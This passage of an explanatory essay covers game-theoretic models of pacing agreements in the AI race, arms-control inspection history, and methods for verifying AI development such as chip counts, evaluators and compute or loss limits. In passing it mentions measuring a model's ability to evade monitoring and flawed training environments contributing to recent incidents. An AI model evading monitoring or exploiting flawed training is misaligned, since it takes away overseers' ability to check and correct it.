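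(If the disaster rate rises as the firms get further ahead of safety research, the regions no longer cover every case. The condition for the middle one uses the highest rate the firms could ever face, while the condition for the last uses a kind of average over the whole race.)

Monitoring matters in the middle region, where both firms follow grim trigger. The threat to race is credible, because slowing down would cost a firm more in profits than it saved in risk, whatever it believes about its rival's hidden progress. A violator faces a rival that keeps pacing for time L and then races. If it races throughout, it gets

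B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL)(1/a − 1/b),

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. Here 1/a is what it would get if the rival never found out, and 1/b is what it would get if the rival knew at once. The longer the lag, the closer the payoff moves to 1/a. Setting B(L) equal to the value of pacing, P, gives the longest lag at which neither firm gains by cheating:

L* = (1/a) ln[(1/a − 1/b)/(1/a − P)].

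At a disaster rate of 0.9, a is 2.4 and b is 2.9. Pacing is worth 0.400, while cheating is worth 0.417 if the rival never finds out and 0.345 if it finds out immediately. The ratio in the brackets is 4.31, so L* is ln(4.31)/2.4, or 0.61. At a rate of 0.6, cheating is worth 0.476 if the rival never finds out and 0.385 if it finds out immediately. The ratio is then 1.20, and L* is only 0.09.

| Disaster rate | Longest lag L* |
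|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 | No limit |

At a lag of 0.61, a violator is 0.30 ahead by the time its rival reacts, and it keeps this lead. Its profits are 36 percent higher than in a level race, as long as no disaster happens. Retaliation prevents further gains but doesn't erase the existing lead, so it deters less as the lag grows.

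As in the formula for ω̄, greater danger makes a longer delay acceptable. Quick monitoring is most needed in races of moderate risk, where pacing is only slightly better for both firms than racing.

### Rivalry, safety research and calendar time

The value of a lead affects L* even more than the danger does. Suppose the disaster rate stays at 0.9 and α and β rise by the same amount, so that joint pacing and joint racing are worth the same as before and only the gain from being ahead of the rival changes. With α = 3 and β = 2, L* falls from 0.61 to 0.19, and with α = 4 and β = 3 it falls to 0.12. Even if two firms agree completely about the danger and the benefits of pacing, they could need news of each other's actions five times as fast if they compete more fiercely for the same customers.

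Faster safety research has the opposite effect, since it lets firms advance more quickly without risk and so leaves a cheater less to gain. At a disaster rate of 0.6, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens L* from 0.09 to 0.28. At g = 0.7, the firms can keep to the safe pace at any lag. Where inspection is difficult, spending on safety research might therefore help sustain an agreement as much as spending on inspectors, provided the research does raise the safe speed.

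These lags are in model time units, whose length in years depends on the discount rate. If a firm discounts at 10 percent a year, r = 3 makes one unit 30 years, so L* is about 18 years at the higher disaster rate and 2.6 years at the lower one. At 50 percent a year, the figures are 3.7 years and six months. The 10 percent rate implies that racing flat out raises a firm's profits by less than 7 percent a year, before subtracting what its rival's progress takes away. That is a poor description of the AI industry. The example shows what the acceptable lag depends on, but it isn't a basis for setting an inspection schedule. Gan's response window is also illustrative, but it is in calendar months.

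### Equal firms, known risks and truthful signals

Both models have two identical firms, though *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows one to start ahead if there is no lag. The leader may then wait for the follower to catch up before both settle at the safe pace, but if safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to race and keep its lead. The results for L* assume that the firms start level. Cooperation is not necessarily easier between equals. In Gan's model, two equally capable countries can sustain an agreement only if a secret lead must reach nearly seven months to be decisive.

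If each active firm also adds to the risk, one firm's exit makes the race safer for those that remain, and Fudenberg and Koh suspect that this could encourage them to continue for longer. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. Their model, like Armstrong and his co-authors', is static, so it cannot show how quickly a firm would need to learn of a rival's restraint.

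The assumption that everyone knows the risk is harder to defend. In the example with α = 0.5, a firm that put the disaster rate at 0.4 instead of 1 would rationally keep going even after seeing its rival stop, exactly as the type that never stops would. "Trust" in *Racing to Ruin* can therefore mean confidence that a rival shares one's view of the danger, on which AI developers do not all agree. Disagreement would also affect the calculation of L*. Two firms that both believed in a disaster rate of 0.9 could tolerate a lag of 0.5. If one of them privately believed that the rate was 0.6, it would gain more from cheating (0.44) than from pacing (0.40).

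It also matters whether the danger ends when the firms stop. If the technology they have already built stays as dangerous as it was when they stopped, a firm bears the existing risk in any case, so it compares its gain from going further only with the growth of the risk. It stops when its rate of profit growth falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the speed at which the disaster rate is rising. In the example with the rising disaster rate, this ratio never reaches 0.4, while a firm that is level with its rival can always raise its profits at a rate of 0.8. The upper limit of 3.5 therefore disappears, and even instant observation no longer guarantees that the race ends. A uniformly higher risk would make firms even less inclined to stop, since firms that expect a disaster anyway have less of a future to protect.

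Errors in the signals do limited harm, at least when racing is very dangerous. Suppose a firm receives a report that its rival has stopped, and that if the report is false, the rival will never stop. With the numbers used for ω̄, a 5 percent chance that the report is true is enough to make stopping better for the firm than racing forever. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the chance must be 19 percent. False alarms about violations also do limited harm in the example with L*. If one occurred every two time units on average and set off a permanent race, the value of pacing at a disaster rate of 0.9 would fall from 0.400 to 0.391, and the longest acceptable lag would fall from 0.61 to 0.51.

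Deliberate concealment is far more damaging. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that everything a firm develops reaches the market after exactly time L. A real firm can decide what to release. Suppose it keeps releasing models at the agreed pace, races in secret, and then releases everything at once. Its rival sees the jump immediately and races from then on. At a disaster rate of 0.9, this pays if the firm holds back its progress for longer than 0.15, a quarter of the lag that the model could tolerate. At a rate of 1.5, where the safe pace is supposed to survive any lag, it pays after 0.34. The firm runs no risk while it builds its lead, and when the rival finds out, the lead already exists. (This calculation keeps the paper's assumption that unreleased models endanger nobody. If they were dangerous inside the laboratory, secret racing would be less attractive to the firm, but worse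 for everyone else.)

Watching a rival's releases, however promptly, would not prevent this. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, work inside the firm. An evaluator who saw unreleased models would shorten the lag and keep a firm from choosing when its rival finds out.

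## Why do rivals refuse the monitoring that an agreement needs?

An inspector who can see enough to catch a violation will usually see other things too. Someone checking a base for banned missiles also learns how the base is guarded, and an evaluator inside an AI firm also learns its trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control.

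Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation for arms races, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can end its rival's fear by allowing inspections. The expense of inspections was the obstacle in Gan's model, but Coe and Vaynman think it is usually negligible next to the cost of arms or war. If both sides would gain from an agreement, something else must keep the suspected side from allowing inspections.

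### Enough transparency, but not too much

In their model, two states divide a disputed prize every period. State B can arm, and state A wants to prevent this. (An appendix gives similar results for two states that can both arm.) Each period runs as follows:

1. A learns whether it has caught B investing in arms in the previous period.
2. A either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the prize.
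3. B admits or excludes inspectors. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and a rejection also leads to conflict.
4. If B accepted, it decides whether to invest in arms. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and everyone learns of a success at once.

"Conflict" can mean a war, sanctions or an arms race. A detects an investment by B with probability q, which is higher if B admits inspectors, and there are no false alarms.

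Suppose the prize is worth 1 per period and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 10. An investment costs 0.3 and succeeds one time in five. A conflict is worth 4 to A and 5 to B while B is unarmed, and 9 to B once it has new arms. Without an agreement, B would invest, and A would rather start a conflict than wait for B to succeed. That conflict would leave them with 9 in total, a joint loss of 1.

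An agreement saves that 1, and A can use the saving to reward B for not arming. Let G be the saving, N the value of conflict to B once it has armed, and P what B gets if A catches it. B complies if

δ[λ + q(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(N − P) − k.

The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by q, the chance that A finds out. The right side is B's expected gain from one attempt to arm, here 0.9 × 0.2 × (9 − 5) − 0.3 = 0.42. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement. In the example, q must be at least 33 percent. If A's spies catch only 10 percent of investments, an agreement needs inspectors.

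What the inspectors learn may also help A in a conflict, and A might then break the agreement to exploit it. B has its own way out, which is to expel the inspectors and arm openly. The agreement must be worth at least as much to each side as these alternatives. With A(q) for the value of conflict to A after inspections, and V for what B gets if the agreement collapses, this security requirement is

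1 + δA(q) + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The 1 is the current period's prize, which the two rivals divide before either can break the agreement. In the example, expelling the inspectors and arming is worth 4.92 to B, so A(q), which starts at 4, cannot exceed 4.53.

Now suppose that every ten percentage points of detection beyond what spies provide raises the value of conflict to A by a fixed amount and lowers its value to B by the same amount.

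| A's gain per ten points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection that B can safely allow | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 41% | 63% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 57% | 37% | No |

In the last row, inspections good enough to deter B would also tempt A to attack. Lower rows require better detection because A must get more for keeping the agreement, which leaves less to reward B.

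In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether B was complying, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of cheating immediately and be no worse off than if it had never made an agreement. In the model by Caro-Burnett and his co-authors, however, war can be unavoidable even between states that see everything. Those states divide the prize in proportion to their arms, whereas Coe and Vaynman's can offer each other any division of it to avoid war.

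The trade-off is worse when the banned activity is small, quick or close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning such material into bombs. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to check the ban on making bombs, because that work looks like ordinary explosives testing. Inspections also threaten a closed society more than one in which newspapers already report on the army and the economy.

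### Inspectors in Saddam's palaces

Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon before 1991 and kept the experts who could try again. American intelligence had missed much of this work. Investigators discovered hidden parts of the nuclear programme and most of the biological one only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Only very intrusive inspections, therefore, could have reassured the United States.

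Such inspections put Saddam himself in danger because the United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected.

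Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

This account conflicts with Baliga and Sjöström's paper on ambiguity, in which Saddam keeps his enemies guessing to deter them. Coe and Vaynman rely on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence that Saddam was trying to deter Iran in this way and ample evidence against it. The pattern of obstruction supports Koblentz, since almost every visit that Iraq obstructed was to a palace, a security office or a similar site. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials also discuss the risk that inspections posed to the regime.

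Coe and Vaynman's further claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off is harder to accept. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 with the right to enter any site immediately, including the palaces. By March 2003 they had found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, and the United States invaded anyway. A few months of access could not show what Iraq would do after sanctions ended, but no inspector could have settled that doubt about its future intentions.

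### Secrecy by choice

In Coe and Vaynman's model, B would willingly prove its compliance if it could do so without revealing anything else. In other models, states have a reason to hide the arms themselves. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, consider two states that start with no secrets, arm, and then bargain. They show that in a large class of such models the states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about their strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

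Meirowitz and Ramsay give a small example in *Investing in Failure* that helps explain this. Two states can split a prize of 1 equally, but they fight over it if either refuses. Suppose that arming costs 0.18 and that a state's payoff from fighting, before subtracting this cost, is as follows:

| | Rival unarmed | Rival armed |
|---|---|---|
| **State unarmed** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **State armed** | 0.7 | 0.2 |

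A state that was sure its rival was unarmed would secretly arm, refuse the split and get 0.7 − 0.18 = 0.52 instead of 0.5. If each state was sure the other was armed, both would accept the split, and either could secretly save the cost of arming. Neither certainty can last, so each state arms at random, here with probability 20 percent. Arming and not arming are then both worth 0.42. Armed states refuse the split, hoping the rival is unarmed, and war follows in 36 percent of pairs.

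If the states could see each other's arms before bargaining, there would be no war, but both would be worse off. Two armed states would no longer fight by mistake, so arming would be safer. Each state would then do better by arming whatever its rival did, so both would arm, accept the split and get 0.32 each.

This holds only if the rivals meet once. If they played the game repeatedly and could see each other's arms, grim trigger would keep both unarmed at any discount factor above 0.1. The openness that lowers welfare in the static game would let them get 0.5 each in the dynamic game, provided that a war did not eliminate the loser.

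Random arming also appears in a repeated model by Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, which Arlt (2018) reviews in *Arms Races and the Onset of War*. In the model, states choose low, middle or high spending on arms without seeing the rival's choice, and war breaks out only when one state's spending is high and the other's is low.

Uncertainty about strength can lead to an arms race without leading to war. Kydd (2000), in *Arms races and arms control*, formalises the hawks' view that states build weapons to deter rivals and gain better terms. One state makes an offer, both can then arm, and the first state makes another offer before either can attack. According to Arlt, the states neither race nor fight if both know each other's strength. If one state is unsure of the other's income and power, they may race, but they still find a settlement that both prefer to war. In this version, a state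 hides what it could afford to build, which an inspector would not learn by only counting weapons.

A state may also hide its strength so that an enemy will prepare for the wrong war. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that leaders have often had easy and credible ways to reveal their capabilities. In 1887, for instance, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria to make Russia accept his terms. But an opponent that does not know what it faces may choose a worse strategy, so a state can prefer silence even when openness has no other drawback.

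Secrecy is dangerous because a rival may attack without conclusive evidence that a state is arming. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, find that this can happen when investments in arms can stay hidden. If rivals can see every investment, peace prevails because the threat of preventive war deters them from arming.

### What spies and satellites could count

Rivals can avoid the trade-off by limiting only what each can count from outside. The great powers did this in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which restricted large warships. Shipyards took years to build a battleship and could not easily hide it, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long and considered inspectors unnecessary. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought these mattered little.

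The treaties held down the number of large warships until Japan and Germany abandoned the limits in the 1930s. Meanwhile, competition in aircraft and armies continued. Factories that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections for any limits on air or ground forces. Britain refused because inspections would reveal that its military stocks had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

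In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles and bombers and send inspectors into each other's territory to enforce the freeze. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials privately disliked the idea too, because inspectors might have learned about American warheads and the devices that helped them get through defences.

The SALT I agreement of 1972 had no inspectors. It limited launchers, meaning silos and the missile tubes on submarines, because each side could count these by satellite but could not count the missiles themselves. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. Neither side could count the warheads on each missile by satellite. Both countries began to put several on one missile, and their arsenals grew rapidly during the 1970s although the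 number of launchers changed little. Under SALT II, which was signed in 1979 but which the United States never ratified, every missile of a type that either side had tested with multiple warheads would count as carrying them.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT I to better satellites, which made the agreement possible to check. The Soviet Union also had much less to lose by signing in 1972 than it would have had in 1964. American satellites had photographed Soviet missile sites since the early 1960s, but as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind. By 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States.

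American motives were also mixed. John Maurer shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and military advantage through the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

### Letting inspectors see less

Managed access means admitting inspectors but controlling what they see. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a form of it for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not keep track of them.

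The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union rejected them, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept them either. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have allowed Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

The solution was to station inspectors permanently at the gate of just one missile plant in each country. The Soviet plant made the SS-25, a permitted missile with the same first stage as the banned SS-20. American engineers designed a scanner that measured the second stage inside the closed canister, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart without learning how the SS-25 worked.

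Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what inspections would expose. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the General Staff warned that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. Mikhail Gorbachev and his allies concluded that the generals were mostly protecting themselves. In the model, a state weighs the risk to its own security, but the people who opposed inspections also had reputations to lose.

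By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty. American officials knew that the inspections could miss some violations. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

The START treaties went further by letting inspectors check the warheads on missiles. START I, signed in 1991, assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could check that a missile carried no more than that. By the end of 2001, both sides had cut their strategic forces to the treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads, as counted under its rules.

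New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required each side to declare how many each missile carried. Inspectors could choose a missile and check the number, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The host covered the warheads first, so inspectors could count them but not study their design. The count left out stored warheads and short-range weapons, and a bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry.

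Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, Vladimir Putin complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect Russian defence facilities. This is close to the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The inspection rules had not changed since 2011, but Russia now saw the inspecting country as a party to attacks on its bases. Russia may also have been using the treaty as leverage in the wider dispute over the war, so Putin's explanation is only weak evidence of his motive.

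Russia said it would still observe New START's limits, and in September 2025 Putin offered to do so for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Satellites could have checked the number of silos and submarines, but not the number of warheads on each missile. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, which ended the last treaty limits on American and Russian strategic weapons.

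### Inspectors from a third party

Rivals can also ask an outside body to report whether each is complying and to keep everything else secret. This removes the trade-off in principle, but, as Coe and Vaynman note, both sides must trust the inspectors to report any cheating they find and to keep spies out of their teams. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out.

Chemical weapons are a more successful case. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention combines an international inspectorate with managed access, which lets a host cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty. This arrangement resolved a dispute inside the American government. In 1984 the Defense Department had wanted unimpeded access to all government facilities, and the intelligence agencies had objected that this would apply to American sites too. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every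 declared stockpile, but Syria had kept some weapons out of its declaration. Members can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases. Critics saw this as a serious gap because Iran could test explosives for a bomb there. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspecting the bases might have revealed targets for a future US attack, so Iran would probably have refused an agreement that required such inspections.

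Good monitoring was not enough to preserve the agreement. The United States no longer wanted it and left in 2018, although the agency was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its terms. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants that the agency had inspected for years, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. No public evidence shows that the attackers used the inspectors' findings, but the bombing of inspected plants may make other governments more reluctant to admit inspectors.

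### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

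In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because it saw little military use for them. Its restraint therefore did not depend on Soviet compliance. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would not have given up its weapons without a way to check on its rival. The treaty recorded a choice the United States had already made, and it gave the Soviet Union little reason to make the same one.

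The discovery did not lead to inspections. Although the United States had been deceived, it preferred the risk of more cheating to exposing its own laboratories. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who write that the United States passed up the chance to obtain routine inspections in the 1990s, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. In 2001 it also rejected a draft agreement on verification, partly because inspections might reveal defence and commercial secrets.

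### How well the history tests the models

To show that arms control is rare, Coe and Vaynman cite how much states spend on arms, mostly without agreed limits, rather than counting agreements. Military spending in 2016 was about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 percent of world output. They calculate that the three rivalries they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That share shows that the rivalries mattered, but it does not show how much of the spending an agreement could have prevented, or how often other rivals failed to agree for other reasons.

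Documents from several governments show officials weighing what they would learn from inspections against what they would reveal. A 1951 CIA report described the problem in almost the same terms as the model. It is harder to show that the trade-off decided the outcome, because there is no independent measure of its severity. Coe and Vaynman call it severe in the INF talks that failed and mild in those that succeeded. The new inspection plan partly explains the difference, but so does the arrival of Gorbachev, who wanted an agreement for many other reasons.

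The historical record provides even less evidence about how much detection is enough. When inspectors find no violation, they may have deterred one, or the state may never have wanted to cheat. Governments also mainly sign agreements they expect to work, so the success of managed access in the treaties that used it does not show that it would have worked in the negotiations that failed.

A refusal to admit inspectors is equally consistent with several of the models. One way to tell them apart is to offer a monitor that reveals only compliance. A state should accept it if it is protecting other secrets, but still refuse if it wants to hide its arms. The Soviet Union accepted the scanner at its missile plant, which suggests that it had been protecting other secrets there. No such device existed for its biological laboratories, where it was hiding the weapons themselves.

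## How well can rivals observe each other's AI development?

As of late 2026, rivals can see much of the hardware behind each other's AI and can test released models. They can see little of a developer's algorithms, its unreleased models or the work its chips are doing unless the developer grants access or a spy obtains the information.

| What a rival wants to know | How it can look | Accuracy | Delay | Intrusiveness |
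|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | Sales and export records | Fair, worse after resale or smuggling | Months | Low |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, public records | Good for big sites, poor for disguised ones | Short, since building takes many months | None |
| Power use | Utility data, meters on site | Shows how hard the chips work, not at what | Almost none with a meter | Low to moderate |
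| Released models | Public tests | Fair | As long as the developer waits to release | None |
| Unreleased models | Evaluators inside the company | Fair to good | Days or weeks | High |
| Use of computing power | Network taps, repeating samples of the work | Unproven at full scale | Hours or days | Moderate to high |
| Algorithms | Staff, spies, evaluators | Patchy | Unpredictable | Very high |

These are rough judgements, because few of the methods have faced a developer that was trying to cheat.

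### Chips, buildings and power

Training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips. One such chip, Nvidia's H100, costs $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Ordinary chips are a poor substitute even in large numbers because they have too little memory and exchange data too slowly. The largest successful training run on scattered machines had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model.

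A secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would need roughly 32,000 H100 chips for three months. This assumes that each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40 percent of that in training. The chips would cost about $1.3 billion and draw more than 20 megawatts, before cooling.

A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A meter on the power line has much the same limitation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images and public information only as supplements to more robust methods.

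### What released models reveal

Anyone can test a model once it is on the market. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on an index of general capability, with a likely range of 151.5 to 158.4. Frontier progress on this index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, while a measure from METR, the evaluation group, shows a 40 percent acceleration in October of that year. Outsiders with only public models could therefore tell that the pace had changed, but the two measures differ on when and by how much.

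These tests may also be growing less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities in AI research are getting harder to measure.

Estimates of China's lag also rely on tests of released models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity.

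Such figures measure the gap between releases. If American developers held their models back for four months and Chinese developers for one, a three-month gap between releases would mean a six-month gap between their internal models. Access is also uneven, since a rival can download Kimi and examine it directly but can only send questions to a closed American model.

Developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a METR report from May 2026 on this gap. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses OpenAI figures that show a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to the company's next internal model. In Fudenberg and Koh's theory, a longer lag of this kind makes an agreed pace harder to sustain.

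### Inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a study of how far AI was speeding up AI research at the company. It is a good test of how much a rival can learn from an evaluator with high access. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

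METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that confidential details could help rival developers move faster. A rival therefore sees METR's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. This arrangement is close to the monitor that reveals only compliance. It protects Anthropic's secrets, but the rival has to trust METR.

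Even with access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained unsure what to make of the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator who saw everything still could not monitor a company's progress perfectly if the company itself did not know how fast it was progressing.

Anthropic also publishes its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much AI research AI systems perform, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power among uses. The company plans to have outside evaluators track such figures. Until they do, the figures are self-reports, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) does not accept as a substitute for external oversight.

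### Is computing power a good signal?

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on computing power because it is the easiest input to count. Critics of this approach gained new evidence in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high.

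Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, was one of those who had to revise theirs. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he explains that he had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or the work of some 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he thought 25,000 more likely. He had worked partly from assumptions about Anthropic's profit margins and the number format it used in training. An inspector with access to the site could estimate this much more accurately, so his error casts more doubt on estimates made from a distance than on limits on computing power.

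The anonymous user backslashN, who started the discussion, raises the harder problem that if leading models need so little computing power, someone could train a dangerous one on a smaller, less conspicuous cluster. This would undermine plans that let everyone share better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them.

Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities take. He guesses that Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, may have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations. New training methods might cut that to a third, but that would still be 10²⁶, and later models would need more. Another commenter takes the middle view that secret projects are easier than the planners assumed, so a pause can't last as long.

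The earlier calculation supports Nesov for now. Baker and colleagues want to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At 40 percent efficiency, 5,000 H100s could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, a sixth of 10²⁶. But if better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds every year, then in less than two years those 5,000 chips could do in three months what takes 10²⁶ operations today.

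Training runs are also only part of what the chips do. Companies use many of them for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that limits on this use would slow research. He uses an equation in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

If AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive, progress roughly doubles. If the company also quadruples its computing power for research, progress quadruples. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts the share below half once he allows for the additional computing power. If he is right, an inspector who can learn how many chips a company assigns to research can infer a good deal about the pace of that research, even when the final training runs are small.

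### Limits on loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a different yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5, although he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

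Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's curve in return, but he described three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

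Loss is also easy to manipulate, because a developer could change its training so that the figure looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. And a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more in the second, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

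Comparing companies is also difficult because, as Mowshowitz points out, loss depends on the training data and on how a model splits text into pieces. He notes that OpenAI's chart shows little improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although the company's products became far more capable in the almost three years between them. He still finds the measure useful for following one company's models over time. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give at least as much weight to how much model-building work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

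Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Each reflects the danger more directly than loss does, but a rival couldn't check any of them from outside before the model's release.

### Six ways to check an agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives three examples of verification goals: locating computing power, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and proving that test results are authentic. Baker and colleagues similarly say that an inspector has to confirm that declared work follows the rules and that no undeclared work is going on at known or hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent methods, which they call layers.

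| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their own work | Severe security problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total work, which must match the declarations | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
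| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Hard for third parties to confirm |

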